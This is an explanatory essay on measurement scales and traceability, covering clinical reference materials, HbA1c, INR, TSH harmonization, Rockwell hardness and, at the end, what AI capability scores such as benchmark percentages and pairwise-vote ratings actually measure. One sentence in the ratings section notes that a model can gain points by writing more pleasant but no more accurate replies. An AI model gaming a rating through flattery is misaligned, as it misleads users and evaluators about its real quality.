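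The commutability of many reference materials is unknown. *Standardization in laboratory medicine*, a Spanish report from 2018, lists the reference materials for the routine tests in its quality programme. Of the seven entries for materials made from serum or tissue, it lists one as commutable, two as noncommutable and four as unproven. AACC, the American Association for Clinical Chemistry, attributes the scarcity of suitable reference materials mainly to inadequate commutability. In 1994, Dybkaer and Storring asked that the guidelines for each material state the procedures for which it had proved suitable.

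A manufacturer can sometimes use a noncommutable standard by correcting for its bias. In the opening example, the maker of assay B could treat the standard as containing 80 units when calibrating B, and B's results on patients' samples would still agree with A's. *IFCC working group recommendations for correction of bias caused by non-commutability* (Camara, Budd and colleagues, 2020) sets out how to do this. The correction is specific to one assay and holds only while the bias stays constant. To find the figure of 80, the manufacturer has to compare B with another method on patients' samples, which is most of the work of a commutability study.

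Patients' samples can also replace the standard. Whole blood is too unstable and uneven to make good stored standards, so *Recommendations for establishing metrological traceability for in vitro diagnostic measurement procedures* (Johansen, Weykamp and colleagues, 2026) allows a manufacturer to calibrate directly with patients' blood that a reference method has measured. Such samples are commutable by nature, but they soon run out or spoil, whereas an ampoule of freeze-dried material can last for decades.

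### The six hierarchies of ISO 17511

ISO's *In vitro diagnostic medical devices* (2020), the second edition of the standard ISO 17511, specifies how manufacturers should document the chain from a patient's result to its reference. Its stated aim is for patients to get equivalent results whichever assay is used. *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (Theodorsson, 2022) explains the standard's six calibration hierarchies.

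| Hierarchy | Highest reference | Reaches the SI? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pure certified material and a reference procedure | Yes | Cortisol |
| 2 | Reference procedure that defines the measurand | Yes | Enzyme activity |
| 3 | Reference procedure calibrated with one particular pure calibrator | Yes | Glycated haemoglobin |
| 4 | International conventional calibrator and the protocol that gives it a value | No | Substances with a commutable WHO standard |
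| 5 | International harmonization protocol | No | TSH |
| 6 | Manufacturer's own reference material | No | New markers with no outside reference |

In hierarchy 1, a metrology institute weighs a pure substance and dissolves it to make a primary calibrator. A reference procedure uses this calibrator to assign a value to a second material, usually pooled human plasma, which has to be commutable. The manufacturer calibrates its best method with the plasma, uses that method to assign a value to an in-house working calibrator, and uses the working calibrator to assign values to the calibrators it sells. The hospital's instrument measures the patient's sample against one of those calibrators. Five steps with uncertainties of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 3% give a combined uncertainty of about 4.4%.

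Hierarchy 2 is an exception to the general rule that a quantity defined by a procedure lacks SI traceability. An enzyme's activity depends on the temperature, the acidity and the other chemicals in the reaction, so it has no meaning without an agreed procedure that fixes these conditions. But the procedure measures the amount of substance converted per second, which has an SI unit. In hierarchy 3, the reference procedure detects only part of the molecule, such as a fragment of a protein. The result can be traced to the SI because chemists can weigh or count a pure form of that part.

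In hierarchies 4 to 6, a result can still be metrologically traceable, but to an agreed material or protocol rather than to the SI. Hierarchy 6 is the weakest, because the chain ends inside one company. The manufacturer may prepare a purified substance, assign it an arbitrary value and use part of one batch of calibrators to set the value of the next. Its results can be consistent for years while a competitor reports the same substance in units of a different size.

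The first edition dates from 2003. By the time of the revision, some assays that claimed traceability to higher-order references still gave highly discordant results for patients, according to *Database Newsletter*, a 2021 JCTLM report. A traceability statement alone was therefore weak evidence of agreement. The second edition requires manufacturers to validate the chain by showing that results for patients' samples are traceable. It also requires the uncertainty of the final result to stay within a maximum that suits the medical purpose.

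The 2020 edition also added the harmonization protocol of hierarchy 5, and a companion standard, ISO 21151, gives its detailed requirements. The protocol is for substances with neither a reference procedure nor a suitable reference material. The organisers send the same panel of samples to the participating manufacturers, assign each sample an agreed target value, and ask each manufacturer to work out a formula that brings its assay's results into line with the targets. The manufacturer can apply the formula when it assigns values to its working calibrators or to the calibrators it sells, or in the instrument that reports patients' results. It must also include the formula's uncertainty in the total uncertainty. JCTLM's *Harmonization as a method for standardization in laboratory medicine* (2022) presents the method as a way to obtain equivalent results when no proper reference exists.

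### Glycated haemoglobin: two scales and one equation

Glucose in the blood attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. The proportion of haemoglobin with glucose attached, called glycated haemoglobin, reflects a person's average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, and doctors use it to diagnose diabetes and adjust treatment. An American trial of diabetes treatment, published in 1993, showed how this proportion relates to eye, kidney and nerve damage. Doctors' targets and the percentage scale both came from that trial. The scale depended on the trial's chromatographic method, which counted some other substances as glycated haemoglobin, so its percentages were too high.

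IFCC published a reference method in 2002. An enzyme cuts a short piece from the end of one of haemoglobin's protein chains, and the laboratory measures how many of the pieces carry glucose. Mixtures of pure glycated and unglycated haemoglobin serve as calibrators, so the results, in millimoles per mole, are traceable to the SI. Laboratories that maintained the two scales compared them on the same blood samples and found a stable linear relation:

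older percentage = 0.0915 × (mmol/mol) + 2.15

The common HbA1c treatment target of 7.0% corresponds to 53 mmol/mol, and the diagnostic limit of 6.5% to 48 mmol/mol. Written as a percentage, 53 mmol/mol is 5.3%, so a patient whose result went from 7.0% to 5.3% could have thought their diabetes had improved when only the scale had changed. Reporting results on the SI-traceable scale in mmol/mol reduces that risk.

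The constant 2.15 means that a sample with no glycated haemoglobin would read about 2% on the older scale. The older scale is therefore an interval scale, like Celsius temperature, even though its values are percentages. A patient at 10% has about 2.8 times the glycated haemoglobin of a patient at 5%, rather than twice, because the two values convert to 86 and 31 mmol/mol.

One equation can link the two scales because both laboratory networks measure the same kind of sample and the relation between their results hardly varies. By contrast, the ratio between the two factor VIII assays depends on the product being tested. The equation also lets doctors convert the results of the 1993 trial and keep using its evidence without repeating it.

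Hospitals still need commutable blood to check their instruments against either scale. *Investigating the Factors Affecting the Commutability of Hemoglobin A1C Frozen Pooled Blood* reports that Thailand's quality programme uses frozen pooled blood traceable to an IFCC procedure. An Australasian programme that uses processed blood is unsuitable for one manufacturer's instrument, and its organisers direct users of that instrument to a programme that uses fresh blood.

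### The international normalized ratio

Patients who take warfarin to prevent blood clots need regular tests, because too little of the drug allows clots and too much causes bleeding. In the test, a laboratory adds thromboplastin, a reagent that starts clotting, to the patient's plasma and times how long a clot takes to form. Thromboplastins differ in sensitivity. With one, the patient's clot may take twice as long as a healthy person's, and with another only 1.41 times as long, although the same person gave both samples. In 1983 WHO adopted the international normalized ratio (INR) to put such results on one scale:

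INR = (patient's time / normal time)^ISI

The international sensitivity index (ISI) describes the reagent. If healthy plasma clots in 12 seconds, a patient's time of 24 seconds with a reagent of ISI 1.0 gives an INR of 2.0. With a reagent of ISI 2.0, the same patient's plasma clots in about 17 seconds, or 1.41 times as long as healthy plasma. Raising 1.41 to the power of the ISI again gives an INR of 2.0.

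The exponent comes from a calibration experiment. A laboratory measures fresh plasma from healthy people and from patients on stable warfarin treatment, using both the new reagent and a reference thromboplastin, and plots the logarithms of the clotting times. If the points lie on a line with slope *c*, then

ratio with reference = (ratio with new reagent)^*c*

and the new reagent's ISI is *c* times that of the reference. WHO fixed the ISI of its first reference thromboplastin at 1.0, so an INR is the clotting ratio that the patient would have had with that reagent. The experiment compares the two reagents on patients' own plasma and needs no artificial sample to stand in for it, so no stored plasma has to be commutable.

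A less sensitive reagent has a higher ISI, which magnifies errors in the clotting ratio. A 5% error in the ratio changes the INR by 5% when the ISI is 1.0 and by about 10% when it is 2.0. An error in the ISI itself does not change the INR of a healthy person, whose ratio is 1, but its effect grows as the INR rises. If a laboratory uses 1.8 for a reagent whose ISI is really 2.0, it reports a true INR of 2.0 as 1.87 and a true INR of 4.0 as 3.48, so it underestimates the risk of bleeding most in the patients at highest risk.

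Agreement between INRs also depends on the kind of patient. Warfarin lowers a particular set of clotting factors, and the calibration includes only healthy people and patients on warfarin or similar drugs. Liver disease lowers clotting factors in a different pattern, which changes the relation between two reagents. Two laboratories can then report different INRs for the same patient even though both have the right ISI for warfarin. The INR formula has a condition like commutability, because it works only for samples that behave like those in the calibration.

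### Thyroid-stimulating hormone: agreeing on an average

TSH assays shared a WHO standard, with the unit carried over at each replacement, but they gave different results for the same patient samples. One possible cause was the matrix, because manufacturers supplied the standard in different artificial solutions. Gaines-Das, Bristow and Brettschneider (1991), in *The effects of common matrices for assay standards*, tested this with nine manufacturers. They dissolved the WHO standard in serum that contained almost no TSH, so that every kit could use the same calibrator. Results varied between laboratories about as much as they did with the kits' own calibrators. This makes the matrix a less likely cause, and makes two others more likely: the hormone itself, whose attached sugar groups differ between the pituitary gland and the blood, and the antibodies in the kits.

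In a 2014 study, an IFCC committee compared TSH assays on patient samples instead of using the reference standard. *A Progress Report of the IFCC Committee for Standardization of Thyroid Function* describes how eight manufacturers measured 94 serum samples with 14 assays. The committee set the target for each sample at the trimmed mean of all the assays, which leaves out the most extreme results. If five assays give 3.0, 3.6, 4.0, 4.2 and 6.0 for a sample, dropping the highest and lowest gives a target of 3.93, and the lowest assay has to raise its result by about 31%. Before recalibration, the assays agreed reasonably well in the middle of the range but less well at the low and high concentrations that indicate disease. After the manufacturers recalibrated to the targets across the whole panel, almost all the remaining scatter came from random error within each assay.

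The committee's next study, published in 2017, included 14 manufacturers and used a more elaborate statistical method to set the targets. Recalibration reduced the coefficient of variation between the assays' means from 9.5% to 4.2%. It also reduced the largest difference between the assays' estimates of the upper limit for healthy people from 2.13 to 0.77 mIU per litre. Afterwards, 14 of the 15 assays met the specification for bias, but only eight met the one for total error, which also includes each assay's random error.

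*Thyroid Stimulating Hormone and Thyroid Hormones (Triiodothyronine and Thyroxine)*, a 2023 review, reports that results could differ by up to 50% between assays in the 2017 comparison. The same blood sample could therefore fall on different sides of a treatment limit depending on the assay, as it could after a change of standard. Laboratories can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each assay, but a limit set for one assay may not apply if the patient is later tested with another.

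Unlike SI traceability, harmonization depends on which assays took part, because its target is an average. The consensus value that WHO gives a standard has the same weakness. The panel of patients' samples also runs out, so the next panel needs to be measured alongside it to keep the scale in place. In the 2017 study, four manufacturers measured the original panel and the first follow-up panel in parallel.

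The same committee had a reference procedure for free thyroxine, the thyroid hormone that circulates unbound in the blood. All 13 assays read lower than the reference at middle and high concentrations, where they differed from each other by up to about 30%. At low concentrations they differed by up to about 90%. Adjusting the assays to match the reference would raise most patients' results, so laboratories would have to replace their limits and explain the change to doctors. Manufacturers may find an average easier to accept, because about as many assays read above it as below it and most would have to change less.

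### SARS-CoV-2 antibody tests in WHO units

After WHO established the SARS-CoV-2 antibody standard, manufacturers of commercial binding tests published factors for converting their results to binding antibody units (BAU). Researchers at the Medical University of Vienna ran serum from 69 people through five commercial tests about three weeks after a first dose of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. The tests ranked the people similarly, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.94, but systematic differences remained after conversion to BAU. Two tests can correlate perfectly without agreeing, for example if one always reads exactly twice as high as the other.

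Some tests measure only IgG, one class of antibody, and others measure all classes. Some use the whole spike protein as the target, and others use only the receptor-binding domain, the part that attaches to human cells. The standard is plasma from people who had recovered from infection, and their mixture of antibodies differs from that of someone vaccinated three weeks earlier. Each test has a single conversion factor based on the mixture in the standard, so the factor is accurate for a vaccinated person only if the test responds to that person's mixture in the same way.

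These differences mattered most when researchers tried to identify a protective level of antibody. An analysis of the British trial of the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine estimated that 80% protection against symptomatic infection, mostly with the Alpha variant, corresponded to 264 BAU per millilitre of antibody against the whole spike, or 506 BAU per millilitre of antibody against the receptor-binding domain. The first threshold was uncertain even for the assay used, with a 95% interval of 108 to 806.

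Transferring the threshold to another test adds another error. Suppose a hospital's test reads 40% lower than the trial's test on vaccinated people, though both give the right value for the standard. A person who measures 264 BAU on the trial's test would measure 158 on the hospital's. A doctor who applied the published threshold would conclude that this person was poorly protected. To use the threshold safely, the hospital would have to compare the two tests on serum from vaccinated people and derive its own threshold. In May 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration advised against using antibody tests to judge a person's immunity after vaccination.

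Vaccine developers could often do without a common unit. When Pfizer and BioNTech applied to extend their vaccine to children aged 5 to 11, they compared the children's neutralising antibody levels with those of young adults, for whom a trial had already shown protection. They measured both groups with the same assay, so any bias shared by both groups cancelled out.

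## Hardness scales: quantities defined by a procedure

Most of the units described so far depend on a stored sample, which laboratories may compare with other samples by any method that works. Metalworkers instead define hardness by agreeing on a detailed procedure, and whatever number it produces is the hardness. A steel bar therefore has a Rockwell hardness only in relation to the Rockwell test, whereas a patient's blood contains a certain mass of haemoglobin whether or not anyone measures it.

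Stanley Rockwell invented the Rockwell test in 1919 while working in a ball-bearing factory, to check the hardened rings in which the balls run. According to the NIST guide *Rockwell Hardness Measurement of Metallic Materials* (Low, 2001), it is now the most widely used method for accepting and controlling metal products. The test is fast and cheap, leaves only a small dent and usually needs no highly skilled operator.

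### The Rockwell C test

The American standard describes thirty Rockwell scales, each with its own combination of forces and indenter, the hard point that presses into the metal. The C scale, mainly for hardened steel, uses a diamond cone with an angle of 120° and a rounded tip with a radius of 0.2 mm. The test has four steps:

1. The machine presses the diamond into the metal with a preliminary force of 98.07 N, the weight of 10 kg, and after a short hold records the depth. This pushes the tip past minor surface flaws, so the measurement starts below the surface.
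2. The machine adds 1,373 N, which brings the total force to 1,471 N, the weight of 150 kg, and holds it for a few seconds while the metal yields.
3. It removes the additional force but keeps the preliminary force. The metal and the machine's frame spring back.
4. After another short hold, it records the depth again.

If *h* is the increase in depth between the two readings, the hardness is

HRC = 100 − *h*/0.002 mm

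Suppose the diamond is 0.012 mm deep at the first reading and 0.122 mm deep at the second. Then *h* is 0.110 mm, which is 55 steps of 0.002 mm, and the hardness is 100 − 55 = 45 HRC. Subtracting from 100 gives harder metals higher numbers, since the diamond sinks less far into them.

### SI-traceable parts and a conventional number

Technicians can trace every measurement in this test to the SI, including the forces in newtons, the depth in millimetres, the holding times in seconds and the shape of the diamond. NIST's *Rockwell C Scale Hardness*, a 2013 certificate for one of its steel test blocks, gives the tip radius of the laboratory's own indenter as 199.06 ± 1.97 µm and its angle as 120.00 ± 0.02°. The hardness number is still not an SI quantity, which seems odd because *h* is a length.

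The definition of the measurand explains this oddity. The number measures how much deeper a diamond of this shape goes into the metal under these forces, held for these times. No equation of physics predicts from this number, for all metals, the result of using another force or a longer hold. The SI-traceable measurements show that a laboratory followed the procedure, but they give no reason to choose 1,471 N over another force.

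Around 2000, for example, the international standard suggested changing the traditional forces, which are round numbers of kilograms-force, to round numbers of newtons, so that 98.07 N would become 100 N and 1,471 N would become 1,500 N. Low, Pitchure and Flanigan, in *The Effect of Suggested Changes to the Rockwell Hardness Test Method*, measured the effect by varying the forces in small steps on NIST's machine. One block read about 73 on the A scale, which uses the same diamond with a total load of 60 kg. Its reading rose by 0.858 points for each extra kilogram of preliminary load and fell by 0.393 points for each extra kilogram of total load. Rounding would add 0.20 kg to the preliminary load and 1.18 kg to the total load, so the unchanged block would lose about 0.3 points. The loss would reach 0.8 points on the diamond scales and almost 3 on some scales that use a ball as the indenter.

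The researchers concluded that industry would have to define new Rockwell scales. Changing the test force to a rounder SI value would have changed the quantity being measured, whereas converting a mass from pounds to kilograms doesn't change the mass.

A laboratory could instead report *h* in micrometres, much as it reports enzyme activity in SI units under an agreed procedure. That result would be traceable to the metre, but it would still depend on the diamond, the forces and the times as much as the hardness number does.

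### Calibrating the parts or the whole

A factory can link its hardness readings to a reference in two ways. It can calibrate each component of its machine, such as the force system, the depth gauge and the indenter, to the SI. Or it can test a steel block that already has a hardness value and compare the reading with that value. In *Traceability of Industrial Rockwell, Brinell, Vickers and Knoop Hardness Measurements*, Low, Germak and Herrmann (2010) consider both methods valid.

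No internationally recognised reference block exists, so a national institute has to use the components. It assigns values to primary blocks with its calibrated machine. Calibration laboratories use these blocks to check their own machines, then use those machines to assign values to the blocks that factories buy.

Checking a hardness machine's components catches a wrong force, a worn depth gauge or a misshapen diamond, even at hardness levels for which nobody sells a reference block. It misses any influence that nobody thought to measure. It also gives errors in newtons or micrometres, and converting them to hardness points takes experiments for each scale, hardness level and material. Testing with a reference block checks the whole machine at once, including influences nobody has identified, and gives the error directly in hardness points. However, the result applies only to one material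 at one hardness level, and the test misses errors that cancel each other out.

Errors in the two loads can cancel on the 73-point block. A machine whose total load is 1 kg too heavy reads 0.39 points low. If its preliminary load is also 0.46 kg too heavy, that error raises the reading by 0.39 points, and the machine reads the block correctly even though both forces are outside the limits in the American and international standards. On a softer steel or another metal, the errors may not cancel.

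Technicians create this situation when they adjust a machine until it matches the block, a practice called block chasing. Low reports that some equipment makers believed most American Rockwell machines would fail a full check of their components. In *A New Era for Hardness Testing* (Dusharme, 1999), a manager at a tester manufacturer said 90% of machines had incorrect forces or depth readings, and a manager at a competitor blamed block chasing for a one-point jump in American results during the 1960s. Both men sold testers, and the article gives no data for either claim.

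A draft revision of the American standard required regular checks of a machine's components. McGhee, who was a member of the revision committee and the president of a tester company, writes in *Myths of the Hardness Testing Standard* that some manufacturers admitted many early models would have failed such checks when new. The committee dropped the requirement and asked for a component check only when a machine fails on the blocks. That is reasonable for a factory that tests one kind of steel near the hardness of its blocks, but less so for a calibration laboratory. Low, Germak and Herrmann urge such laboratories to check their machines' components frequently.

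A larger problem with comparing blocks with blocks is that if every laboratory adjusts to its neighbours and none checks its forces and diamonds independently, all their scales can be off by the same amount and nobody will notice. Song, Smith and Vorburger (1995) warned of this in *A Metrology Approach to Unifying Rockwell C Hardness Scales*, three years before the United States changed its scale.

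### The 1998 change to the American scale

Until 1998 the United States had no national hardness standard. A few companies made test blocks. At the request of an ASTM task group, NIST compared the blocks on the American market, testing four Rockwell scales at three hardness levels each. Sam Low, who ran NIST's hardness programme, told Dusharme that blocks at the hard end of the C scale differed by as much as one point. American readings between 50 and 70 HRC were also 0.5 to 1 point lower than European and Japanese ones. Manufacturers had tolerated both differences, but foreign customers began to require traceability to a national standard, which American companies could not offer.

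NIST began work on a new Rockwell hardness scale in 1991 with a machine bought from Italy's national metrology laboratory. In June 1998 it released its first hardness blocks, at nominal values of 25, 45 and 63 HRC. According to a note in the 2003 edition of ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Rockwell Hardness and Rockwell Superficial Hardness*, the new scale agrees with those of other industrialised countries, and materials measure "slightly harder" on it than on the standards the United States had used for 75 years.

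McGhee puts the shift at up to 0.80 points (1.6 µm of depth) at 63 HRC and usually negligible by 50 HRC, while Dusharme reports 0.5 to 1 point between 50 and 60 HRC. The estimates probably differ because there was no single old scale to compare with. Low's guide shows the greatest difference at the hard end and warns that it could vary by as much as 0.5 points, depending on whose blocks a company had used.

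Even this small shift mattered to anyone working near a limit. Suppose a drawing requires 58 to 62 HRC and a factory's gears have always read 61.6. On the new scale they read 62.3, and the customer rejects gears that are no different from last year's. If the factory softens the steel to get back under 62, it ships gears that are softer than the ones that worked well in service. McGhee advised leaving the heat treatment alone and changing the specification. Dusharme's article also suggested printing both the old and new numbers during the transition. Some companies also needed new diamonds because their machines could no longer match the blocks with the old ones.

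When WHO replaces a standard, it tries to keep the unit the same size. NIST did not try to preserve the readings of the previous 75 years, because the procedure, not the old blocks, defined the scale, at least in principle. NIST carried out that procedure with better machines.

The written procedure left room for disagreement. Two countries could both follow it and choose different holding times, and an international comparison in 1999 found significant differences between national scales. A manufacturer quoted by Dusharme said that NIST had selected a dozen diamonds that met the specification and found that they did not perform alike. In 2001 the American definition therefore named a specific machine, indenter and test cycle. By 2010 a working group of CCM, the committee that also looks after the kilogram, had agreed on a more precise definition for the C scale, but not yet for the others.

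NIST's current blocks, SRM 2810a, 2811a and 2812a, have the same three nominal values as the first ones. *Certification Report for SRM 2810a, 2811a, and 2812a* (Ahure Powell, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST certified them under conditions consistent with the CCM definition. The laboratory checked its forces with load cells and its depth system with laser interferometry, both SI-traceable, and compared its results with those from its earlier certifications and from international comparisons. Each new block has its own expanded uncertainty, an interval meant to contain the true value with about 95% confidence.

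The 2013 certificate for SRM 2811, the predecessor of the middle block, shows where such an uncertainty comes from. It gives ±0.16 HRC for the block's average hardness. The standard uncertainties are 0.067 for the diamond, 0.038 for day-to-day changes, 0.020 for the machine, and 0.019 for the block's uniformity and the repeatability of the readings. Combined in quadrature, they come to 0.082, which NIST doubles to get the stated uncertainty. About two thirds of the variance comes from the diamond, which was the hardest component to specify in the written definition.

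The ±0.16 applies to the average over the block's surface, but hardness varies slightly from place to place. Low, Liggett and Pitchure (1998), in *A New Method of Certifying Standardized Rockwell Hardness Test Blocks*, explain that the variation is smooth enough to model. NIST therefore makes seven indentations and predicts the hardness at eleven untouched places, with an uncertainty of ±0.18 or ±0.19 HRC. Each test leaves a dent, so a user can test each place only once, and the block is eventually used up, like an ampoule.

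### Are the steps equal?

The formula for HRC seems to allow more than a ranking, although Low, Germak and Herrmann call hardness an ordinal quantity. Going from 60 to 50 HRC increases *h* by 20 µm, from 0.080 to 0.100 mm, and going from 50 to 40 HRC increases it by the same amount, to 0.120 mm. As a measure of depth, HRC is therefore an interval scale like Celsius, so steel at 60 HRC is not one and a half times as hard as steel at 40 HRC.

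Engineers care about how well a metal resists deformation, though, and depth is only one way of looking at that. In the Vickers test, a machine presses a diamond pyramid into the metal, and the operator measures the average diagonal *d* of the square dent it leaves. The hardness number is the force divided by the sloping area of contact, or

HV = 0.1891 *F*/*d*²

with *F* in newtons and *d* in millimetres. The usual conversion tables for steel pair the two scales as follows.

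| Rockwell C | Increase in depth, *h* | Vickers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.120 mm | 392 |
| 50 | 0.100 mm | 513 |
| 60 | 0.080 mm | 697 |

The steps from 40 to 50 and from 50 to 60 are equal on the Rockwell C scale, but they correspond to increases of 121 and 184 points on the Vickers scale. There is no measure of hardness independent of the test to show which scale is right.

This affects averages. Suppose one batch of steel contains a bar at 40 HRC and a bar at 60, and another contains two bars at 51. The second batch has the higher mean on the Rockwell scale, 51 against 50, but the first has the higher mean on the Vickers scale, about 545 against 528. The same reversal occurred with the two hospital wards. Averaging over a narrow range is safe because any smooth renumbering of a scale is nearly linear over a short enough range. NIST can therefore average seven readings that differ by a fraction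 of a point, and attach an uncertainty to the result, even if hardness is strictly ordinal.

The Mohs scale, which geologists use, only ranks minerals in order of hardness. In 1812 Friedrich Mohs ranked ten minerals by which could scratch which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Scratch tests don't measure how much harder one mineral is than another, so the differences between Mohs numbers can't be meaningfully compared. In indentation tests, corundum (9) is about 1.5 times as hard as topaz (8), but diamond is several times as hard as corundum.

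Vickers hardness, at the other extreme, is a force divided by an area, so 500 HV is about 4.9 gigapascals and ratios have a clear meaning. A steel at 600 HV withstood twice as much average pressure under the pyramid as a steel at 300 HV, though it won't necessarily last twice as long in use. The result may also depend on the load, especially when the load is light, so laboratories report the load with the number.

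### What a conversion table can do

An inch is 25.4 mm whatever one is measuring, but the conversion from 50 HRC on the Rockwell scale to 513 HV on the Vickers scale is empirical. It comes from a curve fitted to many pieces of steel tested both ways, and it holds for steels that behave like those pieces. Metals differ in how much they stiffen as they deform and how much they spring back, and the two tests respond to these properties differently, so ASTM publishes separate conversion tables for several groups of metals. Two samples of different alloys can have the same Rockwell hardness but different Vickers hardnesses, and the two tests may even rank samples in different orders.

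The condition resembles commutability. Low advises against converting when the original scale will do, since a converted value is never as accurate as a measurement. He is also cautious about portable testers that bounce a striker off the metal or use electric currents. They can display a Rockwell number by correlation, but he doesn't accept it as a true Rockwell hardness and asks users to report which device produced it.

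### A unit fixed by a sample and a unit fixed by a method

A hardness number is defined by a written test method, and reference blocks serve only to check machines. An IU is instead defined by a stored sample, which leaves the choice of method open, as Dale wanted. If every hardness block in the world were destroyed, NIST could make new ones by following the written method, but an IU has no such procedure for recreating its sample.

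A manufacturer can change its test and still use the IU, but Rockwell laboratories change the scale when they change a force or an indenter. For example, the standards began to allow tungsten carbide balls because steel balls flatten with use and then give readings that are too high. Carbide balls can give readings up to one point lower than steel balls on the B scale, and ASTM required a letter after each result, S for steel or W for tungsten carbide.

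The stored sample also has a practical advantage, because faults that affect it and the unknown equally cancel out. A Rockwell machine measures a part without a reference beside it, so any fault affects the result. Factories partly make up for this by measuring a test block at least once on each day they use the machine, but this checks the machine only on the block.

Actual units don't fit these descriptions exactly. The factor VIII unit is fixed by a sample, but its size for a modified product depends on the assay that the manufacturer chose. The American hardness scale was supposed to be fixed by a method, but before 1998 its working reference was whatever blocks the manufacturers sold. This made it close to a unit fixed by a sample, but without a custodian, a collaborative study or an official sample. Even after 1998, the scale depended partly on one particular diamond.

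### One hardness or many

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" used to measure it. Under this view, called operationalism, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light signals are two concepts, even if the numbers agree, and strictly should have two names. Hardness looks like the ideal case, since each Rockwell scale would be a separate quantity, as would Vickers and Mohs hardness, and it would be a mistake to ask which test gives the real hardness of a steel. NIST's hardness researchers come close to this position in *Rockwell Hardness* (Low, Gettings and colleagues, 1999), which describes the Rockwell number as method-dependent, with no other system that could measure it independently. The letters S and W are consistent with this view because they give different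 operations different names.

Under operationalism, a machine's reading can still be wrong, even though hardness is nothing more than the result of the operations in the definition, because a machine that applies the wrong force is not carrying out those operations. Song and colleagues accordingly speak of a "true value" of the scale, which makes sense as the result of carrying out the definition perfectly.

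The objection to treating each hardness scale as a separate quantity comes from how people use the results. They measure how far a diamond sinks into a gear because the test is quick and often predicts whether the gear will wear out or break. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Rockwell Hardness of Metallic Materials* (2022) states that Rockwell results may correlate with tensile strength, wear resistance and ductility, the ability to stretch without breaking. For many steels, the tensile strength in megapascals is a little over three times the Vickers number. If each test measured only a quantity defined by its own procedure, it would be a strange coincidence that different tests agree so well with each other and with a pulling test that involves no indenter. The obvious explanation is that they all respond to how strongly the metal resists permanent deformation.

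An operationalist can accept the correlations and treat them as empirical laws that connect separate quantities. The need for a separate conversion table for each family of alloys supports this view, because the same table should work for every alloy if the tests measured a single underlying hardness. But this view does not explain why anyone chose these operations over others. Rockwell could have combined forces and times in many ways that gave repeatable but useless numbers. The choice of procedure, and each later decision to improve it, relied on an idea of what the test was meant to predict.

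The operationalist rule is safer for reporting a result or settling a dispute over a shipment, so supplier and customer should name the scale, use the same kind of indenter and avoid conversions. For choosing a steel, the hardness number matters only because of what it correlates with, and those correlations need evidence for the material and use in question. If a Rockwell value of 60 predicts long life in one bearing steel, that alone is not a reason to expect the same from a different alloy.

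## What kind of unit each AI capability score uses

A steel certificate names the Rockwell scale because a hardness of 60 means little without the diamond tip and forces used to measure it. Artificial intelligence (AI) capability scores need at least as much context. Companies publish these scores when they release an AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and outside testers publish more. A score may be a percentage, a rating, a point on an index or a number of hours. Each depends on the choice of tasks, comparison groups and statistics, and on the harness, which is the software, tools and settings testers use to run the model.

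The table sorts five kinds of score by what determines the number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the time horizon.

| Score | What fixes the number | Scale type it can claim | Assumption behind the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | A set of problems, a marking rule and a harness | Ratio for the share solved, at most ordinal for capability | The mix of problems represents the capability |
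| Rating from pairwise votes | The voters, their prompts and the competing models | Interval | One number per model predicts the result of every pairing |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | A set of benchmarks, a statistical model and two anchor models | Interval | A single ability and a logistic curve explain the scores |
| METR time horizon | A set of tasks, human working times and a fitted curve | Ratio | Human working time predicts what AI models find hard |
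| Levels anchored to the world population | Estimated success rates of everyone alive | Ratio for how rare an ability is | The estimates are correct |

### Percentage correct

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. The simplest capability score is the share of problems a model gets right. This share is on a ratio scale when treated as a count of correct answers.

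The count is specific to one test set-up. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what testers should specify, including the model's version, the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use and its budget of text or queries. Changing any of these can change the measurand, as changing the indenter does in a hardness test.

A percentage score is a better measure of the share of problems solved than of capability. Suppose model A solves 90% of a benchmark's easy problems and 25% of its hard ones, while model B solves 75% and 45%. If 60 of the benchmark's 100 problems are easy, A scores 64% and B scores 63%. If only 40 are easy, A scores 51% and B scores 57%. Neither model has changed, so even the ranking holds only for a stated mix of problems.

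Faulty problems also change the percentage. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports on Epoch's review of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The corrections raised the models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. Percentages from before and after the audit are therefore not comparable, though the old ranking is still informative.

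The harness can also change the percentage. For example, a model might score 60% with a plain harness that testers use for every company's models, and 95% with one that the model's developer designed to manage how much earlier material the model keeps in view.

The 60% score is useful for comparing this model with others under equal conditions, while the 95% score shows what it can do with tools made for it. Comparing the 95% with another model's score on the plain harness would be a mistake, like comparing hardness readings from a carbide ball and a steel ball without noting the difference. The choice of score also affects forecasts, because the 60% can rise by 40 points and the 95% by only five.

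### Ratings from pairwise votes

Some qualities, such as how helpful a reply is, have no marking rule. Carro and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena as an example of the alternative, pairwise comparison, in which people see two models' answers and choose the better one. A formula then turns the votes into ratings. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the probability that model A beats model B is

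*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400))

where *R*ᴬ and *R*ᴮ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula, so adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions the same. The 400 is also a convention. The ratings therefore form an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal odds.

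Even the differences between ratings assume that the odds of winning multiply, which may not be true of the votes. If A beats B in 70% of votes and B beats C in 70%, A should beat C in about 84%. If voters like C's style and A beats C in only 60%, no set of three ratings can reproduce all three results. A single rating then has the same problem as a single potency for two preparations whose dose-response lines cross.

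The measurand is also the preference of particular people for particular answers. A model can gain points by writing replies that are more pleasant but no more accurate. Carro and colleagues also warn that the order in which evaluators see the answers can bias their choices. Ratings from two voting sites that use the 400-point formula are comparable only if the sites have some models in common and similar voters.

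### The Epoch Capabilities Index

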